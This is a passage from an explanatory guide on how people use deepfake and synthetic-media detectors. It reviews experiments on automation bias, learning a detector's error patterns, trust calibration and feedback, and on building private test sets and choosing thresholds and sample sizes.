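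In every condition, participants followed a verdict of "real" more often than one of "synthetic". Zhou and colleagues connect this with the *implied truth effect*, in which warnings on some false items make other items seem more credible. But no group judged the faces without advice, so part of the gap may reflect a habit of calling faces real. *Unmasking Illusions* (2024) cites earlier research in which people mistook deepfakes for authentic videos more often than the reverse.

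Participants' stated trust did not predict how often they followed a detector's advice. They rated their trust at 3.75 out of 7 for the supposedly better detector and 3.62 for the other. A survey of attitudes may therefore not reveal whether a team depends too heavily on a detector, so a manager should look at the team's decisions.

### An experiment in which people could revise their answers

Groh, Epstein and colleagues measured how a detector's score changes people's judgements of individual videos in *Deepfake Detection by Human Crowds, Machines, and Machine-informed Crowds* (2021; published in PNAS in 2022). They ran two online experiments with 15,016 participants in total. In the first, people saw a deepfake beside the original video and had to pick out the fake without a detector's help. The second tested the effect of a detector's advice.

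Participants in the second experiment watched one video at a time. The main set contained 50 ten-second clips of unknown actors making uncontroversial statements, and half of the clips were deepfakes. After each clip, participants rated it on a slider from "100% confidence this is NOT a DeepFake" to "100% confidence this is a DeepFake". They then saw a detector's estimate of the probability that the clip was a deepfake and could adjust their rating. The detector had beaten 2,115 other entries in the Deepfake Detection Challenge, a public contest that ended in 2020.

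The main results come from 304 people recruited through Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies. They were right 66% of the time before they saw the detector's score and 73% afterwards. The detector classified 80% of the clips correctly, so its advice helped the average participant, but copying it every time would have helped more. Participants changed their answers in only 24% of trials and spent a median of three seconds on this step.

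Seeing the detector's estimate improved people's accuracy overall because it helped on the 40 clips that the detector classified correctly. Groh and colleagues scored each answer's accuracy as the confidence the person placed in the truth, so somebody who was 82% confident scored 0.82 if they were right and 0.18 if they were wrong. On those 40 clips, accuracy rose by 10.4% on average. On the other 10, where the detector was wrong or undecided, accuracy fell on eight clips and by 2.7% on average. The largest fall, 18%, was on a very blurry deepfake to which the detector gave a 28% probability of being fake.

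Participants' accuracy fell more when the detector was confidently wrong. Participants saw deepfakes of Kim Jong-un and Vladimir Putin that were outside the main set. The detector gave the Kim video a 2% probability of being fake, and the share of participants who identified it correctly fell from 56% to 34%. It gave the Putin video an 8% probability, and the share fell from 70% to 55%.

In these two cases, participants could consider whether Kim or Putin speaks English, sounds like that, or would say such a thing, which the detector could not. Groh and colleagues suggest that the detector failed because its training material consisted of face swaps, while these videos showed the leaders' own faces with altered lip movements. Many participants answered correctly at first, then changed their answer after seeing the score from a detector unsuited to the video. Two videos are too few to estimate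 the usual size of this effect, but they show that it can turn a correct majority into an incorrect one.

The detector and the fakes are both old now. Even at the time, the detector's 80% overstated its accuracy, since it scored only 65% on the contest's full test set of 4,000 videos. Newer work still finds an overall benefit from AI advice. *Trust in AI is dynamically updated based on users' expectations* (2025), for example, reports that it improved people's detection of deepfakes. Groh and colleagues' finding that people and the detector were roughly equal is much less likely to carry over, because current detectors vary so widely in accuracy.

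### How accurate a detector must be to help

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) reanalysed more than 41,000 judgements from ten datasets to see what people do when they disagree with an AI. One dataset was the one that Groh and colleagues collected, and the others covered tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deceptive hotel reviews. People mostly kept their own answer. They switched to the AI's answer 34% of the time when they were wrong and the AI was right, and 20% of the time when they were right and the AI was wrong, so they were only somewhat better at accepting good advice than bad.

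Berger and colleagues also give a formula for the accuracy of a person with advice. Let *p* be the person's accuracy alone and *d* the detector's accuracy. Let *h* be the share of correct opposing verdicts that the person accepts, and *f* the share of wrong ones. If the person's errors and the detector's are independent, and the person never changes an answer that the detector agrees with, the accuracy after advice is

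*p* + (1 − *p*)*dh* − *p*(1 − *d*)*f*

The middle term is the gain from accepting correct advice, and the last term is the loss from accepting wrong advice. The table uses 66% for the person, as in Groh's experiment, and the average acceptance rates of 34% and 20%.

| Detector's accuracy | Person's accuracy after advice |
|---|---|
| 80% | 73% |
| 65% | 69% |
| 55% | 66% |
| 40% | 63% |

The first row agrees with Groh and colleagues' measurements, although their data contributed to the averages. A person gains almost nothing from a detector that is right 55% of the time, and would do better without one that is right 40% of the time, as can easily happen in a failure region. The table assumes that people accept advice at the same rate however good it is. An operator who recognised a failure region could avoid the loss in the last row by ignoring the detector there.

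### People and detectors fail on different videos

Groh and colleagues compared the detector with the average answer of all participants on each clip. On 8 of the 50 clips, the participants' average was right and the detector was wrong or undecided. On another 5 to 12, depending on which group of participants they counted, the detector was right and the average was wrong. Both failed on only two clips: the very blurry deepfake and a clip of an actress filmed from a low angle with glare on her glasses. A person who always knew whether to follow the participants' average or the detector would have been right on 48 of the 50 clips, or 96%.

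Nobody in the experiment had that knowledge, but when Groh and colleagues averaged the answers participants gave after seeing the detector's estimates, the result was still better than either the detector or the unaided crowd. A single participant with the same advice did worse than the detector, so an operator working alone should not expect the benefit of averaging many people's answers.

Recruited participants recognised only 57% of the deepfakes, compared with 84% for the detector, but they and the detector accepted real videos at almost the same rate. The detector did much worse on real videos with two people in them, which gave participants no trouble. Of the 14 grainy, blurry or dark clips, the detector classified about 10 correctly, and recruited participants averaged about eight. An operator using this detector would therefore have had good reason to reconsider a clip they thought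 was real if the detector flagged it, unless it showed two people. This rule is based on a small number of clips and a detector from 2020, so it would need to be tested again for any other tool.

More recently, Postiglione and colleagues also found that combining human and machine judgements improved detection on their home-filmed videos. Adding a second detector is less likely to help, because it often makes the same mistakes as the first.

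An operator deciding whether to trust the detector or themselves on a given item needs a good *mental model*, a working belief about when the detector is right and when it is wrong. They also need a reasonably accurate idea of their own ability, which people tend to lack. In *Fooling the Mind Twice* (2026), 110 participants judged videos from two collections, and their average confidence exceeded their accuracy by about 12 percentage points on one and 13 on the other. People who overrate their ability will tend to reject correct advice. But Groh and colleagues found that answers given with medium or high confidence were much more accurate than those given with low confidence, so an operator has more reason to consider the detector's verdict when they feel unsure.

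### Judging before seeing the score

Having operators commit to a judgement before they see the detector's score may reduce automation bias, but it doesn't eliminate it. Operators who judge first can look at the clip without the score influencing what they notice. Groh's participants did this on every trial, and many still moved towards the wrong answer when the score was wrong.

In the 2025 study of trust and expectations, some participants in a deepfake detection task saw the AI's advice while they were deciding, and others saw it after an initial evaluation. The timing made no difference to their performance. A computational model of their choices indicated that their willingness to agree with the AI depended on their trust in it, which changed with their expectations of its ability. If this is right, an operator with mistaken expectations of a detector will misuse its advice regardless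 of when they see it.

An initial judgement is more useful if the operator can't overwrite it. Berger and colleagues propose a procedure in which one person and the AI judge each item independently. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person judges the item without seeing the AI's answer and makes the decision. Berger and colleagues simulated this with the judgements in their ten datasets, using every possible pair of people. In all ten datasets, the procedure was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, and the gain on Groh's deepfakes was about 4.6 percentage points. About 42% of those videos needed a second person, which is a lot of extra work for a small team.

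The procedure's advantage over advice depends on how accurate the detector is. Across the datasets, the procedure was 10.4 points more accurate than advice when the AI was right, but 11.9 points less accurate when it was wrong. On these averages, the procedure is better only if the AI is right more than about 53% of the time, and some detectors do not reach that level on real-world media. The procedure does worse when the AI is wrong because items that mislead the AI are often hard for people too. When the AI was wrong and the first person was right, the second person rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time, whereas people who received the advice themselves kept their correct answer 80% of the time. A convincing fake that also evades the detector could therefore pass through the whole procedure.

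Newsrooms can adapt the idea without making the second person's vote final. A journalist could record a judgement and the reasons for it, then open the detector's result and look for more evidence if the two disagree. Participants in the experiments could not do this, because they had to answer from the clip itself and could not telephone a witness or trace the original upload.

### Showing confidence, accuracy or reasons

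Another approach is to give operators more information with the verdict. Displaying the detector's confidence might help them discount doubtful results, provided that the detector is less confident when it is wrong. The detectors that Postiglione and colleagues tested were barely less confident when they were wrong. Groh's participants already saw a percentage, and the 2% score on the Kim deepfake made a wrong verdict look almost certain. Groh and colleagues had no comparison group that saw only "real" or "fake", so their results do not show whether the percentage made participants more or less likely to defer to wrong verdicts.

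Vendors can also state how accurate a detector is overall. Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues (2022), in *The Value of AI Guidance in Human Examination of Synthetically-Generated Faces*, found that participants who knew an AI's accuracy agreed with it more and were more accurate themselves. Stating the accuracy helps if the figure holds for the items the operator is judging. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, a false-positive rate unrelated to the quality of the advice changed how people treated flags and clearances. An accuracy figure from a vendor's own test set could have the same effect on operators whose material is much harder.

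A heat map is a common way to explain a detector's verdict. It colours the parts of an image that most influenced the detector, so the operator can check them. In a study by Boyd and colleagues, participants first judged 18 faces unaided and recognised 66% of the authentic ones and 52% of the synthetic ones. They then judged 18 more with the detector's verdict, a heat map, or both. The verdict improved their accuracy, but the heat map without the verdict did not. A heat map only shows where the detector found its evidence, so somebody who can't see anything wrong with an eye or a hairline learns little from a red patch over it. The synthetic faces came from generators that are now several years old, and newer fakes with fewer visible flaws would probably make heat maps even harder to interpret.

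Explanations can also make wrong verdicts more persuasive. Boyd and colleagues cite an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Berger and colleagues examined 16 sets of results in which people received explanations, some with a verdict and some without, and found no clear overall improvement in people's ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

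*LayLens* (2025) describes a tool that translates technical explanations of deepfake images into plain language and shows the suspect image beside a reconstruction of what the original may have looked like. Fifteen people used it on 10 images each. They rated the simplified explanations as clearer and easier to understand, but not significantly more accurate, and 80% said the experience had made them more confident about detecting deepfakes in future. All the images were AI-manipulated, so the study could not test whether an equally clear explanation would have persuaded people that a genuine photograph was fake.

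## What operators learn from experience with a detector

Operators who know which kinds of cases a detector tends to get wrong can ignore its verdicts in those cases. They can learn this through ordinary work, by acting on a verdict, later finding out whether it was right, and adjusting their mental model of the detector. How much they learn depends on the kind of errors the detector makes and how often they find out the truth. The experiments that show this learning most clearly used games, puzzles and general-purpose AI, not media detectors, so applying their results to media work is an inference.

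### Errors that people can learn to predict

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied this learning with an online game. Paid players watched objects pass along an assembly line while an AI called Marvin recommended labeling each object "defective" or "not defective". The player could accept the recommendation or press a button to get the right answer. Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and using the button earned nothing. The researchers assigned the true labels at random, so players could not learn to spot defects themselves and could make money only by learning which objects Marvin got wrong.

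With these payoffs, a player should accept Marvin's label only if it is more than 80% likely to be right. At exactly 80%, the expected gain (0.8 × 4 = 3.2 cents) equals the expected loss (0.2 × 16 = 3.2 cents). The penalty makes the game a little like verification work, where one wrong verdict can outweigh several right ones.

Players improved with practice, though not smoothly. In one game, Marvin was wrong about every small circle. The player lost money on a small red circle and learned to override Marvin's advice on those. She then lost money on small blue circles and learned to override those too, but later accepted a small red one again. After that mistake, she worked out that colour was irrelevant. Her first rule was too narrow, but a rule that was too broad, such as distrusting Marvin on all small objects, would have made her reject good advice. A fact-checker who sees a detector fail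 on one blurry night-time clip has the same problem, because the cause could be the blur, the darkness, the camera or something else.

Simple error patterns were easier to learn. Players earned more when one combination of features, such as red and square, covered all of Marvin's errors than when there were two such combinations. They generally earned less when the objects had more visible features, because there were more possible rules to consider.

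Bansal and colleagues also varied how reliably the rule predicted Marvin's errors. In three versions of the game, Marvin was wrong on 100%, 85% or 70% of the objects that fitted the rule and never wrong on the others. Players learned in all three, but with more difficulty as the rule became less reliable. In a fourth version, Marvin was wrong on 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and 15% of the rest, and the share of players who chose the best action stayed near 50%.

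In all four versions, the best strategy was to use the button for objects that fit the rule and accept Marvin's label for the rest. Even in the fourth, accepting his label for an object that didn't fit the rule earned an average of 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent. Players seem to have missed the pattern because of the scattered errors. Each version had only 25 players. The researchers also discarded the lowest-scoring quarter to remove careless players, so typical players may have learned less than these results suggest.

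Most detectors probably resemble the fourth version. Chandra and colleagues found that many detector errors had no visible feature in common, and that detectors did only moderately worse in some failure regions than elsewhere. Suppose a detector is wrong about 10% of ordinary pictures and 19% of pictures with text laid over them, a gap similar to the one they measured. An operator who has learned the truth about 20 pictures of each kind would see, on average, two errors on the ordinary pictures and about four on those with text. But more than a quarter of the time, the detector would by chance make no more errors on the pictures with text than on the ordinary ones, and the operator would have no reason to suspect a weakness.

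Operators may also be unable to see what distinguishes the cases a system gets wrong, and Bansal and colleagues point out that its errors then look random to them. Errors caused by Skyra's dependence on clips that ended at exactly five seconds would have looked random to anyone who wasn't checking clip lengths.

Operators can quickly learn from experience the limits that are simple and nearly constant. For example, an operator who tried Gemini's watermark reader on a few images they had made in ChatGPT would get the same negative result each time. Experience is much less useful for learning the modest differences in accuracy that make up many of the known failure regions.

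### Updates that break what operators have learned

An update that makes a detector more accurate can lead to worse decisions if the new version makes errors where operators have learned to trust the old one. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, give the example of a doctor who uses a program to predict which patients will have to return to hospital. The program is 95% accurate, and after a year she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes its mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this, so she may follow the program's wrong predictions for them.

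The researchers tested this with the Marvin game, in which players completed 150 rounds. Halfway through, an update raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. For one group, the update only removed errors. For example, Marvin might go from being wrong about all blue squares to being wrong only about small ones. For another group, the update also introduced errors on objects that Marvin used to get right. The first group's results improved. The second group did worse than players whose version of Marvin had stayed at 80%, because they had to learn the error pattern again. The second group's results later stabilised, so much of the harm to their performance occurred while they were relearning.

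The same thing could happen to the moderation team in the earlier worked example. The team had learned to disregard flags on phone recordings of another screen, and 72% of the remaining flags were right. Suppose an update cuts the false positives on phone recordings from 60 to 20 but raises those on other clips from 35 to 60, while the detector still catches 90 fakes. False positives fall from 95 to 80 overall, so the detector is more accurate. But if the team keeps disregarding flags on phone recordings, it will act on 150 flags, and only 90 of them, or 60%, will be right.

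Bansal and colleagues measure this risk with a *compatibility score*, the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. They trained pairs of classifiers to predict reoffending, unpaid loans and deaths in hospital, using 200 examples for the first of each pair and 5,000 for the second. The second was always better overall, but it got wrong between 24% and 60% of the cases the first had got right (compatibility scores of 0.76 to 0.40). Few product updates involve such a large change in training data, so an update to a commercial detector would probably introduce fewer new errors.

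Developers can reduce the number of new errors during training. A program normally learns by minimising a loss *L*, which grows as its predictions get worse. The researchers replace this with

*L* + *λD*

where *D* is the loss on only those cases that the old version got right, and *λ* sets how heavily to penalise new errors. In their tests, developers could gain some compatibility this way without losing much accuracy, although high compatibility cost more. Operators can't retrain a commercial detector, but they could ask the vendor how many previously correct verdicts an update has changed. They may first have to notice that there has been an update, since a tool can change within days, as Google's watermark reader did.

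### Learning what a score means

Operators may also learn to correct a misleading score. If a detector is right much less than 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence, they could learn to read 90% as a lower figure. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested whether people can do this. Their 200 participants watched one-second animations of coloured dots. After each one, an AI named the colour with the most dots and gave its confidence as a percentage. Participants judged whether the AI was right and immediately learned the answer. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so only the stated confidence could help participants judge.

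Each participant completed 50 rounds with one of four AIs. All four were right half the time, but they differed in how their confidence related to their accuracy. With the standard AI, the best rule was to trust answers above 50% confidence. The best threshold was about 75% for the overconfident AI and about 25% for the underconfident one. The fourth AI's confidence was reversed, so answers below 50% confidence were more likely to be right.

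Between the first ten rounds and the last ten, participants' accuracy rose from 62% to 86% with the standard AI, from 55% to 87% with the overconfident one, from 62% to 88% with the underconfident one, and only from 42% to 69% with the reversed one. People with the overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers at first and 19% by the end. The researchers counted participants as having learned if their accuracy over the last 20 rounds was above 60%. By that standard, 44% of participants with the reversed AI did not learn, compared with fewer than 15% with the other three.

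Some of the detectors that Liang and colleagues tested behaved somewhat like the reversed AI, in that they tended to give certain generators' fakes lower "AI" scores than real clips. An operator who encountered only those generators' fakes would do better to treat lower scores as a sign of a fake. In practice, the same detector would also score other material in the usual direction, so the reversal would be even harder to learn than in the experiment.

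Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a model based on log-odds. The log-odds of a probability *p* is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which is 0 at 50%, positive above it and negative below it. If the AI states a confidence of *c*, the person's own estimate *v* that the AI is right is given by

ln(*v*/(1 − *v*)) = *b* + *w* ln(*c*/(1 − *c*))

Here, *b* is the person's baseline trust, and *w* is their sensitivity to the AI's stated confidence. Someone with *b* = 0 and *w* = 1 accepts the stated confidence as it is, while someone with a negative *w* trusts the AI less as its stated confidence rises.

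When the person learns the outcome, they compare it with what they expected. The outcome *g* is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, so the *prediction error* is *g* − *v*. The person then changes both numbers:

new *b* = *b* + *α*(*g* − *v*)

new *w* = *w* + *α*(*g* − *v*) ln(*c*/(1 − *c*))

The *learning rate α* sets the size of the change. The researchers estimated separate rates for *b* and *w*, and for right and wrong answers.

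On average, participants started with *b* = 0.60 and *w* = 0.69. The log-odds of 90% is 2.20, so their log-odds of trust in an answer with 90% stated confidence was 0.60 + 0.69 × 2.20 = 2.12, or 89%. Suppose this answer is wrong and the learning rate is 0.18 throughout, an illustrative value roughly where Li and Steyvers centred their assumptions before they fitted the model. The prediction error is −0.89, so *b* falls by 0.16 to 0.44 and *w* falls by 0.35 to 0.34. Trust in the next answer with 90% stated confidence is now about 76.5%.

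A correct answer would have raised that trust by only about one percentage point, because the person already expected it. After the error, it would take about five correct answers in a row at 90% to restore trust to 89%. The error also affects trust at other levels of stated confidence. The table shows the result with a rate of 0.18 and with the rates the researchers estimated for the overconfident AI.

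| Stated confidence | Trust before the error | After, with a rate of 0.18 | After, with the estimated rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.6% | 42.5% | 24.8% |
| 50% | 64.6% | 60.8% | 54.7% |
| 90% | 89.2% | 76.5% | 81.6% |

With a single rate of 0.18, the person starts to treat the stated confidence as less informative, so they trust high figures less and low figures more. With the estimated rates, the error mostly lowers baseline trust, so they trust the AI less at every confidence level. This is closer to what they should learn about an AI that overstates its confidence. Li and Steyvers conclude that people learn most from the outcomes that are most informative about the AI they are using. Their model matched 75% of participants' decisions, so it describes the learning fairly well but leaves much unexplained.

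The experiment made learning easier because the AI's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones so well that someone using the best rule would have been right 97% of the time. The detectors that Postiglione and colleagues tested offered almost no such separation. Experience can help an operator correct a distorted score, but only if the score tends to differ between right and wrong answers.

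### Learning without feedback

A person who never finds out whether the AI was right has no prediction error to learn from. In the model, *b* and *w* then stay where they started, so the person's initial expectations matter a great deal, and these may be too high. In an experiment reported in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023), people answered sets of 12 trivia questions and estimated how well they and a partner had done. Without feedback, they expected an AI partner to get 3.0 more answers right than they themselves had, and a human partner 0.8 more. With feedback, participants made most of their adjustment in the first four to six sets, but after 16 sets they still rated a high-scoring AI about 0.6 answers above a human partner with similar results.

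Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, directly tested whether people need feedback to judge an adviser. In one experiment, 420 students answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then reconsidered five of them with advice from an AI. The adviser was either helpful, giving the right answer to the first four, or unhelpful, giving the wrong answer to all four. Only some students learned the correct answer after each question. The adviser argued its case to some students in a text conversation, while the others saw only a statement that a particular answer was correct.

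On the fifth question, the adviser always supported a wrong answer. For each student, the researchers chose the question that the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, which averaged 95%. The table shows how many students still switched to the wrong answer.

| Form of advice | After four right answers | After four wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
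| Conversation, without feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Bare statement, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Bare statement, without feedback | 19% | 16% |

Students who received feedback learned to resist an adviser that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the adviser's record made no statistically significant difference (38% versus 48%). But feedback did not always make students more careful. After a conversational adviser had been right for four rounds, two thirds of them gave up a correct answer when it argued for a false one.

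A detector's verdict is more like the bare statement, which persuaded far fewer students than the conversations did. Feedback had a similar effect on students who got only the statement, so people don't need a conversation to learn how reliable an adviser is. An operator who asks a chatbot whether a picture is fake, and gets an explanation with the answer, is closer to the students who had conversations. This operator may find a wrong verdict harder to reject, although the advisers in the experiment, unlike an ordinary chatbot, were instructed to persuade.

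People without feedback can still catch some errors from their own knowledge. Across their four experiments, Jones and colleagues found that the AI persuaded people more often when it argued for the truth than for a falsehood, but only if those people had been confident in their original answer. They estimated the difference at about 17 percentage points for somebody who was 90% confident and about one point for somebody 50% confident. If operators are similar, they will notice a detector's mistakes mainly on clips they could have judged without it, and will miss more mistakes on the difficult clips, where they need the detector most.

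### Beliefs that stay the same after feedback

Even immediate feedback doesn't always change what people say they believe about an AI's accuracy. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people used AI for grammar, travel planning and questions about pictures. In each of 30 trials, participants saw the AI's answer and decided whether to use it. They then learned whether the answer was right and rated their belief in the AI's future accuracy from 0 to 100. The rating did not change in 67.3% of the trials.

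Some of these unchanged ratings may have been reasonable. The researchers compared them with a benchmark in which a person's initial belief *p* has the weight of *S* earlier observations. After *c* correct answers and *f* wrong ones, the belief should be

(*Sp* + *c*)/(*S* + *c* + *f*)

Suppose somebody initially believes a detector is right 80% of the time and gives that belief the weight of ten observations. One correct answer should raise the estimate to 9/11, or about 82%, and one wrong answer should lower it to 8/11, or about 73%. Many people might not bother to move a slider by two points, but a seven-point drop is harder to ignore. Consistent with this, ratings were more likely to change when the outcome was further from what the person expected.

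People who never changed their rating of the AI's accuracy started out about as far off as everyone else. The average gap between their rating and the AI's actual accuracy began and ended at about 30 points, while the others' gap fell from about 31 points to 21. Biswas and colleagues caution that an unchanged rating doesn't prove that a person learned nothing, since people may not move the slider for small changes of mind. Still, their results show that people given feedback won't necessarily use it.

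A belief can also change without affecting what the person does. Biswas and colleagues describe this as a separate failure but did not measure it. Jones and colleagues found a hint of it in their experiment without feedback on low-confidence questions. Students rated the unhelpful adviser as wrong more often than the helpful one (4.0 versus 3.0 on a seven-point scale), but on the final question they followed the two about equally often (89% and 90%). They gave the ratings afterwards, so they may not have had these doubts when they made their decisions. Still, operators who can describe their detector's weaknesses may not act on them when they review a clip.

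### Feedback in media work

Operators rarely get feedback as good as the participants had. Finding out whether a clip was manipulated may require the original file or a witness, and some cases remain unresolved, as they did for the labellers of *Deepfake-Eval-2024*. The resolved cases that an operator learns from may therefore be easier than the unresolved ones, and a detector that did well on them could still be unreliable on the rest.

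Late feedback is less useful than prompt feedback, even when it is correct. If a newsroom learns in June that a verdict from April was wrong, the vendor may already have updated the detector. The journalist may also have forgotten the score or how much it influenced the decision. A written log of the verdict, the tool's version, the journalist's own judgement and whether the media proved to be manipulated would partly solve this. Bansal and colleagues suggest that a running record of a system's errors might help people cope with more complicated error patterns, but they did not test the idea.

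Feedback is also selective, because an operator's decision affects which mistakes come to light. A moderator who removes a genuine video may learn of the mistake when its owner appeals. If a newsroom holds back a genuine video because of a false flag, it may never find out, since there may be nobody to complain. It is more likely to hear about a fake that the detector cleared and that it then published. Two teams with the same detector could therefore form opposite views of it, with the moderators thinking it flags too much and the journalists thinking it misses too much. Neither could estimate how often it misses a fake, because the moderators would rarely recheck cleared clips and the journalists would not know how many fakes it had caught.

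Operators may also count a cleared clip as a success because nobody challenged it. In Li and Steyvers's model, each supposed success would raise the operator's trust. After a month of cleared clips that nobody rechecked, the operator could feel much more confident in the detector without having learned anything about its accuracy.

### An adversary who changes tactics

Experience is useful only while the future resembles the past, and an adversary can make sure it doesn't. The students who had learned to trust a helpful adviser were poorly prepared when it started to argue for a false answer. An adversary can get a similar result without altering the detector, by changing the fakes. If a detector has caught every fake from one generator for months, its operators have good reason to trust it on that material. Somebody who tests other generators until they find one whose fakes the detector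 misses can then exploit that trust.

People may trust a machine with a good record more than a person with the same record. Jones and colleagues compared AI and human advisers in their fourth experiment, in which all participants received feedback. On the final question, participants followed an AI adviser 90% of the time if it had been right four times out of four, and 55% if it had been right twice. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers suggest that people may expect machines to behave more consistently, though the human advisers were also worse at explaining correct answers. Operators who expect a detector to be consistent could be slow to consider that its record no longer applies.

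An adversary who keeps changing methods may also make the detector's errors harder to learn, because each new method adds errors outside the failure regions operators already know. Similarly scattered errors stopped players from learning Marvin's rule. Operators may not realise that someone is causing the errors. In their first experiment, Jones and colleagues asked students why the unhelpful adviser had been wrong. The students rated honest error and deliberate deception as about equally likely (5.7 and 5.9 out of 7), although the adviser had instructions to mislead them.

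What an operator should learn from a detector's failure depends on the cause. If the detector failed on a clip because of ordinary compression, it will probably fail on similar clips next month, so a rule about compressed clips will be useful. If someone designed the clip to evade the detector, the next fake may look quite different, and learning to watch for the last one may not help. Training can warn operators about known failures before they meet them at work, but an operator whose last confirmed result is months old has little basis for trusting the detector on today's fakes.

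## Testing a detector on one's own material

An organisation can measure a detector's limits before a mistake becomes public. It collects media whose origin it knows, runs them through the tool and counts the errors. Unlike daily work, this test immediately shows how often the tool misses fakes and how often it raises false alarms.

Published results are a poor substitute for testing a detector on one's own material. One classifier that Yu and colleagues tested averaged 95% balanced accuracy on eight other image collections but 61% on their own collection of images from circulation.

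### Building the test set

Authentic items can come from the organisation's own archive, where a photographer can supply the original file. Staff can make fakes with current generators or take them from published investigations. Yu and colleagues accepted an image as AI-made only if the evidence concerned that image, not just the story it accompanied. They also chose the images without using a detector. If a detector helps to pick or label the items, the test will favour that detector and any that work similarly.

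A test with too few authentic items can make a useless tool look good. *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 tools on 79 fakes and 21 real photographs. One open-source detector classified 81 of the 100 images correctly by flagging 98 of them as fake, including 19 of the 21 real photographs. A general-purpose model, GLM-5.2, was right about 71 images but flagged every real photograph as fake.

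The authentic items should also resemble the fakes in subject and file quality. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) cites research on collections whose real and synthetic files had different compression histories, so detectors trained on them learned to recognise compression. A newsroom could make the same mistake by comparing its photographers' original files with fakes downloaded from social media. Staff can make a closer comparison by altering one of their own photographs and checking whether the tool flags the altered version and accepts the original.

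The test should include several versions of each item: the original file, a copy posted to a platform and downloaded again, a screenshot, a crop and, for sound, a re-recording. In February 2024 tests that WITNESS staff described for the Reuters Institute, a detector rated a faked robocall in President Biden's voice 74% likely to be fake. When they played the call aloud and tested a recording of it, the detector rated the recording "highly likely real".

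For the fakes, variety is more useful than volume. *Introducing the MNW Benchmark for AI Forensics* (Roca, Postiglione and colleagues, 2025) argues for a fairly small number of samples from as many generators as possible. The collection has 250 images from each of 43 image generators, but only ten clips from each video generator. It also includes real cases in which experts could not reach a conclusion, under a separate label. An organisation could label and keep its own unresolved cases in the same way. It can't count errors on them, but it can see whether the tool gives them confident scores.

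File names should not reveal which items are fake, because a general-purpose AI model may be able to read them. Deshmukh and colleagues numbered their files and kept the answers in a separate list. The test set should stay private. Roca and colleagues advise buyers not to test a detector on their own public collection, because Roca and colleagues cannot stop developers from training on it. Uploading a private set to an online tool gives the vendor a copy, so an organisation should check how long the vendor keeps uploads, leave out anything that could endanger a source, and replace some items from time to time.

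### Recording scores and setting the threshold

For every item, the tester records the score, the verdict, the date, the tool's version and the item's category, such as "night-time phone video, downloaded from a messaging app". Operators need to learn how the error rate differs between categories, which an overall rate would hide.

Operators can also use the scores to check whether the threshold suits their material. In Deshmukh and colleagues' test, the commercial detector Hive had an AUC of 0.90, so it usually gave fakes higher scores than real photographs. But at the standard cut-off of 0.5, it caught only 24 of the 79 fakes and flagged no real photographs. *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (Ali, 2026) reports the same problem in Community Forensics, an open-source classifier that flagged only 150 of 2,000 AI images and one of 2,000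 genuine photographs. The two groups' scores differed, but a cut-off much lower than the default was needed to separate them better.

If a tool shows its scores, the organisation can use a different cut-off from the vendor's. It can set one by ranking the scores of its own authentic items, as described earlier, and then count how many fakes score above it. It should choose the cut-off on one part of the test set and measure the error rates on the rest, because a cut-off fitted to particular items will look better on those items than on new ones. If the tool gives only a yes or no, the organisation can measure the tool's errors but can't change the cut-off.

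### How many items are enough

Suppose a detector wrongly flags a share *p* of authentic items. The chance that it makes no errors on *n* of them is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The largest *p* that is compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>, or roughly 3/*n*

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

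| Authentic items, no errors | Highest compatible error rate | 3/*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 18% | 20% |
| 21 | 13% | 14% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |

The first row shows the calculation behind the earlier warning about NewsGuard's 15 photographs. The second applies to Hive and two other commercial detectors that flagged none of Deshmukh and colleagues' 21 real photographs. DeCLIP, an open-source detector, also flagged none of them, but it flagged no fakes either, so a low false-positive rate means little unless the tool also catches fakes. For 200 clean results, Ali gives an upper limit of 1.83%, compared with 1.5% from the formula above, because Ali's stricter calculation uses a 2.5% chance instead of 5%.

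A single error raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*, and the organisation would need about 470 items to show that the rate is below 1%. Such errors may appear only in a large test. Community Forensics produced no false positives on a subset of 200 photographs and one on the full 2,000.

The calculation assumes that the items are a random sample of the material the organisation cares about. Three hundred frames from one video are closer to one test than to 300. In Ali's study, another classifier wrongly flagged 11% of the 200 photographs but 5.5% of the full set they were drawn from. That gap is too large to be due to chance, so the 200 photographs probably differed from the rest.

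The limit also applies to each category separately, so ten categories would need about 3,000 authentic items for a 1% limit in each, which is more than most newsrooms could manage. Finding a category where the detector often fails takes far fewer items than ruling one out. If a detector misclassifies half of all screenshots, the chance that it gets ten in a row right is about one in 1,000. If it misclassifies 30% of them, the chance is about 3%. A team could sensibly test ten or 20 items in every category, then several hundred in the few where it wants to act on a flag without much further checking.

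### Repeating the test

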